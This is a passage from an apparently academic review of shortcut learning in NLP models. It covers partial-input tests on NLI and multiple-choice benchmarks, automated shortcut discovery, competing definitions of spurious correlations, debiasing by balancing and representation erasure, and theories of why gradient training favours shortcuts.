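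To test their objection, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI with and without the premises. It scored 91% with them and 70% without. They then looked for test examples likely to contain artifacts by picking ones that the model without premises, or a simple word-counting model, had labelled correctly. For 300 of these, they rewrote the premise to change the correct label but kept the hypothesis the same. For example, one hypothesis says a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, which is a contradiction, and the new one puts her in the Sahara, which is an entailment. Another 300 examples came from a related task.

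RoBERTa correctly labeled 76–90% of the edited SNLI examples for five of the six possible label changes. It was clearly using the premise, since a model that ignored it would have kept giving the old label. For the sixth change, from neutral to entailment, its accuracy was only 42%. Its average over all six was 73%, well below its usual 91%, so the artifacts probably still influenced its predictions. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning sign that a model might be ignoring context, but not proof.

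How much a model ignores the premise depends on the dataset it was fine-tuned on. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with one from another example chosen at random. A hypothesis about men shuffling around might get the premise "The dog barked". The right answer is then almost always "neutral", so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Models fine-tuned on MNLI did so only 47–82% of the time, compared with at least 97% for models fine-tuned on the older RTE dataset.

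A strong partial-input score didn't reliably predict this behaviour. On reading comprehension datasets, models that saw only part of the input scored far above the baseline, yet models trained on the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time. Examples in the prompt could make things worse. When the researchers gave a version of GPT-3 nine worked MNLI examples instead of none, its accuracy rose, but the share of answers it changed fell from 93% to 62%. They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised some of the benchmark.

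Random replacement is easy, but it can miss a model's reliance on lexical overlap. A random premise rarely shares many words with the hypothesis, so a model that relies on overlap will correctly stop predicting "entailment" and pass the test, even though it would fail HANS. The method also needs a dataset with varied subjects. Elazar and colleagues dropped SNLI because random premises often contradicted the hypotheses, since so many of its captions describe a man or a woman doing something. Only 70% of the new pairs they checked were neutral.

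Deleting text from the input of a model that normally sees all of it is even riskier, because the result is unlike the model's usual input. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns from MNLI pairs, one recent language model's most common answer rose from 38% to 65% of its predictions. Its accuracy fell by 28.2 points, but by only 20.9 after they corrected for this bias, so about a quarter of the apparent loss came from the bias rather than the missing information.

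### Multiple-choice questions without the question

In most partial-input tests of current language models, researchers take a multiple-choice benchmark, hide the questions and show the model only the answer choices. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the choices alone, and tested it on questions it hadn't trained on.

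On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it got 39% right, where guessing gives 25%. It beat guessing by a wider margin on benchmarks that rely on language models for their wrong answers. It got 61% on a version of MMLU that a model had written from scratch. On two benchmarks where guessing gives 10%, it got 34% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions written with a model's help, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has extra wrong answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

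The result of testing a model without part of the input depends on whether you train the model for the test. HellaSwag asks for the most likely continuation of a short description, and another team had reached up to 70% on it by prompting models without the description. That team released a cleaned-up subset, GoldenSwag, on which prompting worked less well. But a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained for the test got 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. The cleaning had removed cues that prompted models used but left others that a classifier could learn.

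As with the hypothesis-only tests, these scores describe the benchmark, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model which sees the question needn't use the shortcuts. They propose hiding the choices instead, so that the model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether it matches the reference. On hard maths problems, this method agreed almost perfectly with an exact automatic check (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Multiple-choice marking agreed poorly (0.26), mostly because it gave credit to models that couldn't produce the answer.

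In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) examined whether a model that succeeds without the question is necessarily using a shortcut. They tested 12 models that can write out their reasoning before answering, using 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. When shown only the answer choices, all the models beat guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning before answering improved the choices-only score in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning added little. When the questions were visible, reasoning helped in at least 25 combinations.

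The researchers then read 180 of the written traces from three models on ARC. Some of the strategies were plainly shallow. One model picked 1.5 from a list of numbers because it looked the "messiest". Another saw a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle and chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. (The hidden question was about exothermic reactions. When the researchers changed the engine to a gas stove, the trick stopped working.)

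More often, the models used knowledge that the question was meant to test. They ruled out false choices, such as spiders eating grass, or worked out the likely question and answered it. When a model guessed a question and then chose correctly, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose wrongly. The researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of these questions in training, though no guess reproduced the original wording exactly.

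A model can therefore get a high choices-only score in two ways. It may pick the odd one out, in which case the benchmark has a flaw and the score on the full test may be inflated. Or it may use its knowledge of science to reconstruct the question, which is arguably harder than the original task. The choices-only score doesn't show which method the model used, and a newer model's higher score might just mean that it is better at reconstructing questions.

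The reasoning traces can help to separate them if they reflect how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues treat the traces only as "soft evidence". As a check, they planted an obvious cue, such as a duplicated choice. Models mentioned the cue in their traces, and another model could predict the chosen answer from the trace more than 90% of the time. But if training penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model may learn to take them without mentioning them.

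*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automates this distinction. Three models see only the answer choices for each item, pick an answer and guess the question. The tool flags a shortcut if the majority answer is correct but the guessed question doesn't match the real one. In one benchmark, it flagged 21% of the questions. With GPT-5 comparing the guessed and real questions, the tool agreed with human judges 82% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut". However, the judges decided only whether the two questions matched. The tool would also flag an item that the models got right by luck, though the majority vote makes this less likely.

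### Searching for shortcuts automatically

All these methods need someone to suspect a shortcut, write the edits or decide which part of the input to hide. UNMASK, the system that showed BERT and RoBERTa relying on different cues in MNLI, automates the search for shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava gave a language model batches of MNLI examples without their labels and had it propose superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One pattern returns true if the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. Running the code shows exactly how often each pattern occurs with each label.

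The model generated 625 rules, and 172 remained after Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and broken code. They looked for rules with a statistically significant link to a label, checked that the link held in a separate part of the data, and kept the ten best.

They then tested whether a trained classifier used each rule. They first took examples where the pattern was present but the correct label wasn't the one that usually goes with it. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it should wrongly predict the usual label more often on these examples than when the pattern is absent. This happened for all ten rules with both BERT and RoBERTa. But examples with the pattern may differ in other ways, so the errors could have another cause.

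In the second check, GPT-4o therefore rewrote each pair to remove the pattern. The rule's code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, was used to confirm that the relation between the sentences had not changed. If an edit failed, GPT-4o revised it using feedback. A rule counted as a shortcut if the edits significantly lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label. Nine of the ten rules met this criterion on BERT and six on RoBERTa, so the first check alone would have overstated how many shortcuts RoBERTa uses.

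The biggest effects came from word overlap, the shortcut that HANS targets. Removing the overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points on average. Removing negations from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 8 points, and shortening hypotheses that were much longer than their premises lowered the probability of neutral by 11. Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed rules to retrain BERT, and its HANS score rose from 52% to as much as 65%. The search did not use HANS, so this gain is some independent evidence that the rules matter.

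A rule that fails the test may still affect a model's predictions. The pairing of "always" or "every" with "never" or "no" failed the test on both models, but removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by 7 points on average, almost as much as removing negations did. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which may be too few to confirm the effect.

The edits are also a weak point. When the researchers audited 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label, but removing one pattern inevitably changes other things about the sentence. When several patterns occurred together, GPT-4o removed them all at once, so the measured effect of each is an upper limit. The search can also only find patterns that fit in a line of code, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or tone.

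For film reviews, UNMASK found rules based on words like "stupid" and "superb" that predicted the label well, but BERT didn't depend on any of the 13 that had enough examples to test. Rewriting a review to remove the word but keep the opinion changed BERT's predictions by less than a point on average. For toxic online comments, both models depended on all ten rules that the search selected. Several of these were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which shouldn't make a comment toxic. But the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot", and it is much less clear that a model should ignore those. UNMASK measures how much a classifier depends on a word, but a person has to decide whether that dependence is a mistake.

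## Which correlations count as spurious

Whether a model is wrong to rely on a word depends on what counts as a spurious correlation, and researchers disagree about that. For example, in a set of restaurant reviews, "pizza" might be more common in positive reviews because the reviewers happen to like pizza. "Amazing" is more common in positive reviews because of what it means, and "not" is more common in negative ones because people write "not good" more often than "not bad". A model could use all three words to guess whether a review is positive, and it isn't obvious which of them it should ignore.

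In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or a shared cause. Tides and bright nights go together because both depend on the phase of the moon, as Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. You could still predict one from the other quite well, so a correlation that is spurious in this sense can be useful. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The most common complaint, in 44% of the papers, was that a correlation doesn't hold on new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it does harm (28%) or that a person wouldn't use it (18%). Researchers rarely specified which new data they meant, although no correlation holds in all possible data.

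### Every single word

Gardner and colleagues, whose model of biased annotators explains how slight preferences become artifacts, give the strictest definition. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries any information about the label on its own. With two labels, this means

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every feature } x_i$$

Gardner et al. (2021) argue that language understanding tasks are competency problems, so any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. This applies to "amazing" and "not" as much as to "pizza".

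Gardner and colleagues argue that people understand a sentence by combining its words. A fluent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. The correlation between "amazing" and praise reflects how often reviewers use the word in positive and negative reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept that a model should use this correlation if the goal is just to classify reviews accurately, but they object to it when the goal is to build a machine that understands how people express opinions.

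Their data include an exception. In parsing, the combination of "have" and "of" almost determines whether a phrase belongs to the verb or to a noun, because a phrase with "of" hardly ever belongs to "have". They say this correlation is not an artifact, which seems right, but that judgment depends on a fact about English grammar that isn't in the formula.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) compares this definition with two looser ones that other researchers use. One counts a correlation as spurious if there is no genuine reason for it. By that definition, "cat" as a sign of contradiction in SNLI is clearly spurious and "amazing" clearly isn't. "Pizza" is harder to classify because the reviewers really do like pizza. The other definition counts a correlation as spurious if it doesn't generalise. "Pizza" then becomes spurious once the model is applied to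 reviews by people with other tastes. But "amazing" also fails sometimes, so someone has to decide how much a correlation can fail before it counts as spurious.

Gardner and colleagues' rule avoids these judgements, but Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that its logic also applies to combinations of words. Suppose a training set has four examples: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data meet the definition of a competency problem. A model can still memorise the pairs. It will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it will have to guess the label of "good" alone.

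If a single word counts as spurious because context can reverse its meaning, then so do word pairs, longer phrases, and even whole sentences, which sarcasm can reverse. Applied this broadly, the definition leaves nothing that a model can safely learn, which is part of Schwartz and Stanovsky's case that balancing cannot succeed. They also think some of these correlations are worth knowing. Without other context, "amazing" is a good reason to guess that a review is positive.

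### Words that predict the label and words that change it

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes informativeness from counterfactual invariance. A word is informative if seeing it changes the odds of a label. The label is counterfactually invariant to a word if replacing the word would never change the label. For example, "The pizza was amazing" stays positive if you replace "pizza" with "movie", but not if you replace "amazing" with "greasy".

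He uses a small grammar that generates random reviews to show that neither property determines the other. Each review consists of a food, a plain or negated verb, and an adjective, as in "the pizza wasn't disappointing". The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective.

A number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 sets the correlation between food and sentiment. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, while negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews each have probability $(1-\alpha)/4$. If $\alpha = 0.4$, 70% of pizza reviews and 30% of sushi reviews are positive.

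Two more probabilities set how often reviews use negation. A positive review takes the form "was amazing" with probability $\beta_+$ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative review takes the form "was disappointing" with probability $\beta_-$ and "wasn't amazing" otherwise. For each word, the table gives the resulting probability that a review containing it is positive. "Amazing" stands for any positive adjective.

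| Word | Probability that the review is positive | Uninformative only if | Can replacing it change the sentiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | $(1+\alpha)/2$ | $\alpha = 0$ | No |
| amazing | $\beta_+/(1+\beta_+-\beta_-)$ | $\beta_+ = 1-\beta_-$ | Yes |
| wasn't | $(1-\beta_+)/(2-\beta_+-\beta_-)$ | $\beta_+ = \beta_-$ | Yes |

All the words are uninformative only if $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta_+ = \beta_- = 1/2$. This would require reviewers to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was amazing", which real reviewers don't do. Suppose 95% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones use the plain verb. Then a review with "amazing" is positive 83% of the time, and a review with "wasn't" only 20% of the time. These correlations can arise even if no annotator is biased, so Eisenstein thinks Gardner and colleagues blame annotators' bias and priming too much. A larger grammar adds more such conditions,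 so a dataset that meets all of them would be extremely rare.

The grammar also shows that a word can have either property without the other. If $\alpha = 0.4$, "pizza" predicts the sentiment even though replacing it never changes the sentiment. In the perfectly balanced case, neither "wasn't" nor "amazing" predicts the sentiment on its own, but replacing either one reverses it.

Eisenstein would remove correlations like the one for "pizza", where the word is informative but the label doesn't depend on it. These correlations are also the most likely to stop holding, because some reviewers may well dislike pizza, but few would use "amazing" to mean "bad". However, the correlation for "amazing" would weaken among reviewers who use negation more often, and that is the kind of change Gardner and colleagues worry about.

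Identifying which words are spuriously correlated with a label takes some knowledge of the task, as well as counts of words and labels. For instance, you need to know that an actor's name shouldn't decide whether a film review is positive. Nobody can write down all such facts for a whole language, so Eisenstein expects researchers to work with partial lists.

Neither property in his analysis distinguishes "not" from "amazing", since both words can be informative and replacing either one can change the label. Much of the interest in artifacts began with "not" as a predictor of contradiction, and many researchers would rather a model attached sentiment to "amazing" than to "not", but singling out "not" requires a reason beyond these two properties.

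### When a model should ignore a feature

Counterfactual invariance can also describe a model. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define it for a model $f$ and some property $Z$ that shouldn't affect its predictions, such as a film's genre:

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Here $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A model that predicts star ratings fails if replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" changes its prediction.

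Nobody can check this definition directly, because each review exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues derive weaker checks that use ordinary data, though a model can pass them without being invariant. The right check depends on what causes what. A reviewer's rating shapes the text of the review, so among reviews with the same rating, an invariant model's predictions should have the same distribution for every genre. Readers vote on a review's helpfulness after it is written. If sentiment and helpfulness are correlated only because of a shared cause, such as product type, an invariant model's predictions of helpfulness should have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews.

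For cases like star ratings, Veitch and colleagues prove that if only the accidental link between genre and rating changes, the best invariant model on the old data is still the best invariant model on the new data. They let the analyst decide whether a particular link is spurious. Using genre to predict a rating might be reasonable in some applications.

It is sensible to make a model invariant to "pizza" or an actor's name, but it should be sensitive to "not", because "the pizza was good" and "the pizza was not good" need different labels.

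### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) start from this difference in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*. They use two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example would lose its label if you replaced the feature with something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an example with a different label would gain this one if you added the feature. For a label $y$,

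$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y_{\text{replaced}} \neq y \mid \text{feature present},\ Y = y,\ c\big)$$

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y_{\text{added}} = y \mid \text{feature absent},\ Y \neq y,\ c\big)$$

where $c$ is the rest of the text, $Y$ is the example's actual label, and $Y_{\text{replaced}}$ and $Y_{\text{added}}$ are the labels it would have had after the change. Both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over many examples.

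They define the spuriousness of a feature as $1 - \text{PS}$. A director's name in a film review and the word "pizza" are irrelevant features, with low PN and low PS. A negation is a necessary feature, with high PN but low PS. For example, if the premise says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, "the differential will not grow" contradicts it. Removing "not" removes the contradiction, but adding "not" to a random sentence seldom produces one.

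"Amazing" is similar to their example of a sufficient feature, "the movie is brilliant", because adding that phrase to a neutral review would probably make it positive. Context can override almost anything in language, so a strict reading of the definition would make every feature at least slightly spurious. They therefore suggest treating a feature as non-spurious if its PS is high.

To estimate PN, they masked the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples, had a language model fill the gap with something else, and labelled the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. Twenty examples give only a rough estimate, but the difference between punctuation and the other two is large.

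A necessary feature's correlation with the label can also be partly an artifact. In NLI data, "not" correlates with contradiction partly because negation can create a contradiction and partly because crowd workers used it as an easy way to write one. A model can then err by relying too heavily on "not" or by failing to learn how it combines with other words, as in a double negative.

Ravuru and Srivastava view the same features differently, saying that word overlap and negation are logically independent of the NLI label, whereas sentiment words are what a sentiment task measures. The disagreement comes partly from how each team changes the text. Joshi and colleagues replace the word and let the label change. Ravuru and Srivastava rewrite the sentence so that the label stays the same, which is usually possible with a negation ("will not grow" could become "will stay the same size"). The label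 still depends on the meaning that "not" carried, but the sentence can express that meaning without the word.

### Testing for reliance on a necessary feature

You can test whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature by changing the feature and checking whether the prediction stays the same. This test doesn't work for a necessary feature, because changing it often should change the prediction. You can instead keep the feature and change the words around it, to see whether the model treats the feature as sufficient. *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* (2023) applies this idea to questions about images. A biased model may answer "yes" to any question beginning "Is the man", so the paper measures how much of the model's certainty comes from such a feature alone.

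The difficulty is that the new words bring their own demands. Joshi and colleagues show this with two tests of word overlap. One is HANS, the set of sentence pairs with full overlap. The other consists of ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of RoBERTa, on MNLI and got these accuracies, in percent:

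| Model | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments | MNLI entailments | MNLI non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa-large seems to depend heavily on overlap when tested on HANS, but hardly at all when tested on MNLI. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to constructions that are common in HANS and rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences like "Probably the artists saw the authors". A model that can't handle "probably" will fail on that sentence whether or not it relies on overlap. The MNLI score could also make the model look less dependent on overlap than it is, since the negation shortcut gives the right answer for some of the MNLI pairs.

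Newer results on HANS also vary with the construction. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested seven models that choose among fixed answers without writing text. The two with under a billion parameters scored 81–99% on HANS's lexical overlap pairs and 85–87% on its subsequence pairs, but 16–21% on its constituent non-entailments, where the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise. All the models with at least 3 billion parameters avoided this failure. In every HANS pair, all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, so overlap alone can't explain why the small models failed on one construction and did well on the others.

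### Balancing and erasing the two kinds of feature

Joshi and colleagues then compared how remedies work on irrelevant and necessary features. As the irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to the end of some MNLI hypotheses. In the biased data, a quarter of the examples had the exclamation marks, and 90% of those were labeled neutral. The necessary feature was word overlap.

To test balancing, they split the data into examples with and without the feature and made the labels equally common in each group. They then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. When the feature was "!!", the model did about equally well on both groups. When the feature was overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs (over 80%) did poorly on low-overlap pairs (under 20%), especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data.

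This could be because the two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap entailment might depend on knowing that "whole week" means the same as "entire week", and a low-overlap one on knowing that northern Canada is cold. The contrast with "!!" is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the researchers added the marks to sentences that were otherwise alike. A real irrelevant feature, such as a director's name, may also correlate with genre or style. The experiment is also a harsh test of balancing, which would normally leave both groups in the training data.

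The next experiment tried to erase the feature from the model's representation, the 1,024 numbers it computes for each input. The method (iterative null-space projection) trains a simple classifier to detect the feature from those numbers, removes the information that classifier used, and repeats. Erasing "!!" had little effect on NLI accuracy. Overlap became hard to detect after about 300 rounds, and accuracy dropped sharply on high-overlap non-entailments but less on average. With negation, accuracy held up for longer and then dropped suddenly. This many rounds of erasure may well remove other useful information too, but the results fit the idea that the model needs overlap and negation in combination with other features.

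Ravuru and Srivastava got partly similar results with another erasure method. They erased every shortcut that UNMASK had confirmed in each model, most of which involved overlap or negation. BERT's accuracy fell by about 15 points on MNLI and from 80% to 63% on SNLI. RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 84% to 82% on SNLI, perhaps because it had fewer shortcuts to erase.

### What a model still represents after debiasing

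In 2021, Mendelson and Belinkov reported that debiasing a model could make the spurious feature easier to detect in its representation. Joshi and colleagues think this happens because the model still needs the feature. For example, if a model represents "not good" correctly, the presence of "not" can be detected from that representation.

They first tested the explanation on artificial sequences of ten integers. In one task, the label depends only on whether the first two numbers are the same, so the presence of a 2 is irrelevant. In the other, a 2 reverses the label, so detecting it is necessary. They varied how strongly the 2 was correlated with the label and trained a small neural network on each version. As the correlation weakened, the 2 became harder to detect in the network's representation when it was irrelevant, but remained easy to detect when it was necessary, even with no correlation.

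They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on NLI with several debiasing methods. The table shows how easily a simple classifier could extract each feature from the model's representation, and higher scores mean the feature was easier to extract. Subsampling discards examples to balance the data, and Group DRO trains the model to do better on the group where it performs worst. The last two methods give less weight to examples that can be classified correctly using a shortcut.

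| Training method | Punctuation | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Subsampling | 10.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Group DRO | 14.7 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Product of experts | 42.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Debiased focal loss | 48.5 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

No debiasing method made overlap or negation harder to extract from the model's representation. Subsampling and Group DRO made punctuation much harder to extract, but debiased focal loss did not. Even after subsampling, a classifier correctly identified whether the "!!" was present 97.7% of the time. Finding a feature in a model's representation is therefore poor evidence that debiasing has failed, especially if the task requires the feature.

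### Which remedies suit which features

Balancing works best for irrelevant features. If "pizza" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews that are otherwise similar, a model gains nothing by using it. Balancing can also help with "not", but it does so by making rare combinations such as "not bad" a larger share of the training data, which gives the model more practice with them. The model may still do worse on reviews with "not" than on reviews without it, because the two kinds of review require different skills. Training methods that give more weight to counterexamples should have the same strengths and limits.

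Erasing a feature, or penalising a model whenever the feature affects its predictions, makes sense only for irrelevant features. To handle a necessary feature such as "not", a model needs examples of the many ways the word combines with others. These could come from richer contexts, or from interactive data collection in which people look for combinations the model gets wrong. Joshi and colleagues are pessimistic about fixing necessary features through debiasing, and put more hope in large language models, whose pretraining data already includes many such combinations.

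Abstention could help with both kinds of feature when the rest of the input doesn't determine the label. A model given only "the pizza was not" should abstain, however strongly "not" correlates with complaints in its training data.

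## Why training favours the shortcut

Models often learn a shortcut even when the intended feature would fit the training data better. Suppose the shortcut gives the right label on 95% of the training examples and the intended feature gives it on all of them. The shortcut is usually quicker to learn, and once the model has learned it, little error remains to move the model towards the intended feature.

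### A worked example

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss. If the model gives the correct label probability $p$, the loss on that example is $-\log p$. Training lowers the total loss by changing the weights in small steps, and each example pushes on the model's output in proportion to its error, $1-p$. The push is 0.05 if the model gives the correct label a 95% probability, and 0.95 if it gives that label only 5%.

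In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 examples with two possible labels, the shortcut points to the correct label on 950 examples. The intended feature does so on all 1,000, but the model takes longer to learn it. Before training, the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, so every example has an error of 0.5. The signal for a feature is the sum of the errors on the examples where it points to the correct label, minus the sum of the errors on the rest.

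| | Signal for the intended feature | Signal for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1000 × 0.5 = 500 | 950 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = 450 |
| Shortcut fitted at 95% confidence | 950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95 | 950 × 0.05 − 50 × 0.95 = 0 |

At the start of training, the intended feature has a slightly stronger signal, but the model probably still learns the shortcut first when the shortcut is a single word like "not" and the intended feature is a relation between two sentences. Once the model reaches 95% confidence, the effects of the 950 ordinary examples and the 50 counterexamples cancel out, so its reliance on the shortcut stops growing. By then, the signal for the intended feature has fallen to about a fifth of its initial strength.

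Half of the remaining 95 comes from the 50 counterexamples. With only 10 counterexamples and a confidence of 99%, the signal would be 990 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.99 = 19.8. With no counterexamples, the model could keep getting more confident in the shortcut, and the signal would shrink towards zero.

A signal of 95 is weak, but with enough training the model should still learn the intended feature from it. It may not if training stops too early or if it memorises the 50 counterexamples one by one. Once it has memorised them, nothing limits its confidence in the shortcut, and the total error can approach zero even if the model never learns the intended feature.

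### Why the shortcut comes first

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature matches the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the paper's worked example, the shortcut is less predictive than the intended feature but more available.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how far availability can outweigh predictivity. Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. For example, a classifier could separate white swans from bears by colour, which fails only on polar bears, or by shape, which is almost always right. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two labels using only that feature. A simple feature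 needs one piece, with one label on each side. In a complex feature, the labels alternate in bands, so the boundary needs several pieces.

In one experiment, a simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, and each complex feature predicted it perfectly. The networks scored 94–95% on test data. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks were relying on it alone. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the data, the same networks reached 100%, so they could learn the complex features.

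The networks reached 98–99.9% accuracy on the training data, more than they could have reached using the simple feature alone. They had probably memorised many of the exceptions, as in the worked example.

These results come from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work relied on such datasets because their features are easy to identify. The cuts a feature needs are much harder to count in language, so researchers have had to measure availability in other ways.

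### What happens to the slower feature

The shrinking signal in the worked example is known as gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the model's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

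$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

When two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples, making one stronger leaves the model less responsive to the other. The paper proves this for very wide networks that behave almost linearly and are trained with cross-entropy loss.

The paper illustrates the idea with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network can get every position right by following the arrows, and training then does nothing to make it learn chess, although the book contains the information it would need. If new books also had arrows, ignoring everything else on the page could even help, because it would keep the network from fitting accidental details.

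One of the paper's experiments trained networks to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Hair colour determines the label, but blond men make up only 0.85% of the training data. An ordinary network was right on 94.6% of test photos overall, but on only 40.4% of those showing blond men, its worst group. Another experiment, with coloured digits, is weaker evidence for starvation because colour was the better predictor. It matched the label on 80–90% of the training images, while label noise limited the digit's shape to 75%. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* makes a related criticism, that "strength" in this theory mixes predictivity with availability.

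LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study strings of +1s and −1s in which the intended rule and the shortcut depend on different numbers. The intended rule is whether the first two numbers differ, which a model can't tell from either number alone. The shortcut is the third number, which matches the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. They prove that a small network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If the counterexamples are rare enough, the network's accuracy on them tends to zero as the strings get longer, even when it has enough data to learn the intended rule without the shortcut present.

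With a fixed share of counterexamples, they have a proof only for an idealised network with one neuron. Once that neuron has fitted the shortcut, its response to the intended rule grows at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

The factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is the average error per example, which is 0.095 when $\lambda = 0.05$. The logarithm reflects how large the neuron's weights have become. Cutting the counterexamples from 5% to 1% lowers the whole rate from 0.28 to 0.09, so the intended rule takes roughly three times as long to catch up.

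In simulations with enough counterexamples, some neurons learned the intended rule after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, so learning the rule doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut from the network.

### Why more training may not help

Even very long training can leave a model dependent on the shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number was the intended feature and always matched the label. Another was the shortcut, which was ten times as large and matched the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise.

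After 50,000 passes through the data, the model labelled every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

Puli and colleagues trace the preference for shortcuts to the margin, which is how far the model's score favours the correct label. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as margins grow, so training never fully converges. When a linear model can separate the labels perfectly, its weights approach the direction of the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

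The intended feature needs a weight of 1 to do this. The shortcut is ten times larger, so it needs a weight of only 0.1 to do the same for about 900 of the examples. The model can identify the other 100 or so by their noise, since each example has its own 298 random numbers. Puli and colleagues prove that if the exceptions are few, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough, the solution with the smallest weights relies more on the shortcut than on the intended feature. The model has then memorised the exceptions and has almost no error left to learn from.

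They argue that simplicity bias doesn't fully explain this result, because both features are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' definition, and because a preference for simple rules early in training doesn't explain why a model fails to learn better ones later. However, they made the shortcut ten times larger so that the model would learn it faster. The shortcut is therefore still more available to the model, even though its boundary is no simpler.

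Large margins can explain only part of why networks prefer shortcuts. Discouraging them raised accuracy in the worst group from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9% on a dataset of toxic comments in which mentions of certain groups are a shortcut. But Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that networks still preferred the shortcut when margins were controlled. Their analysis suggests that this preference comes from the uneven number of examples with and without the shortcut.

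### What pretraining makes easy to extract

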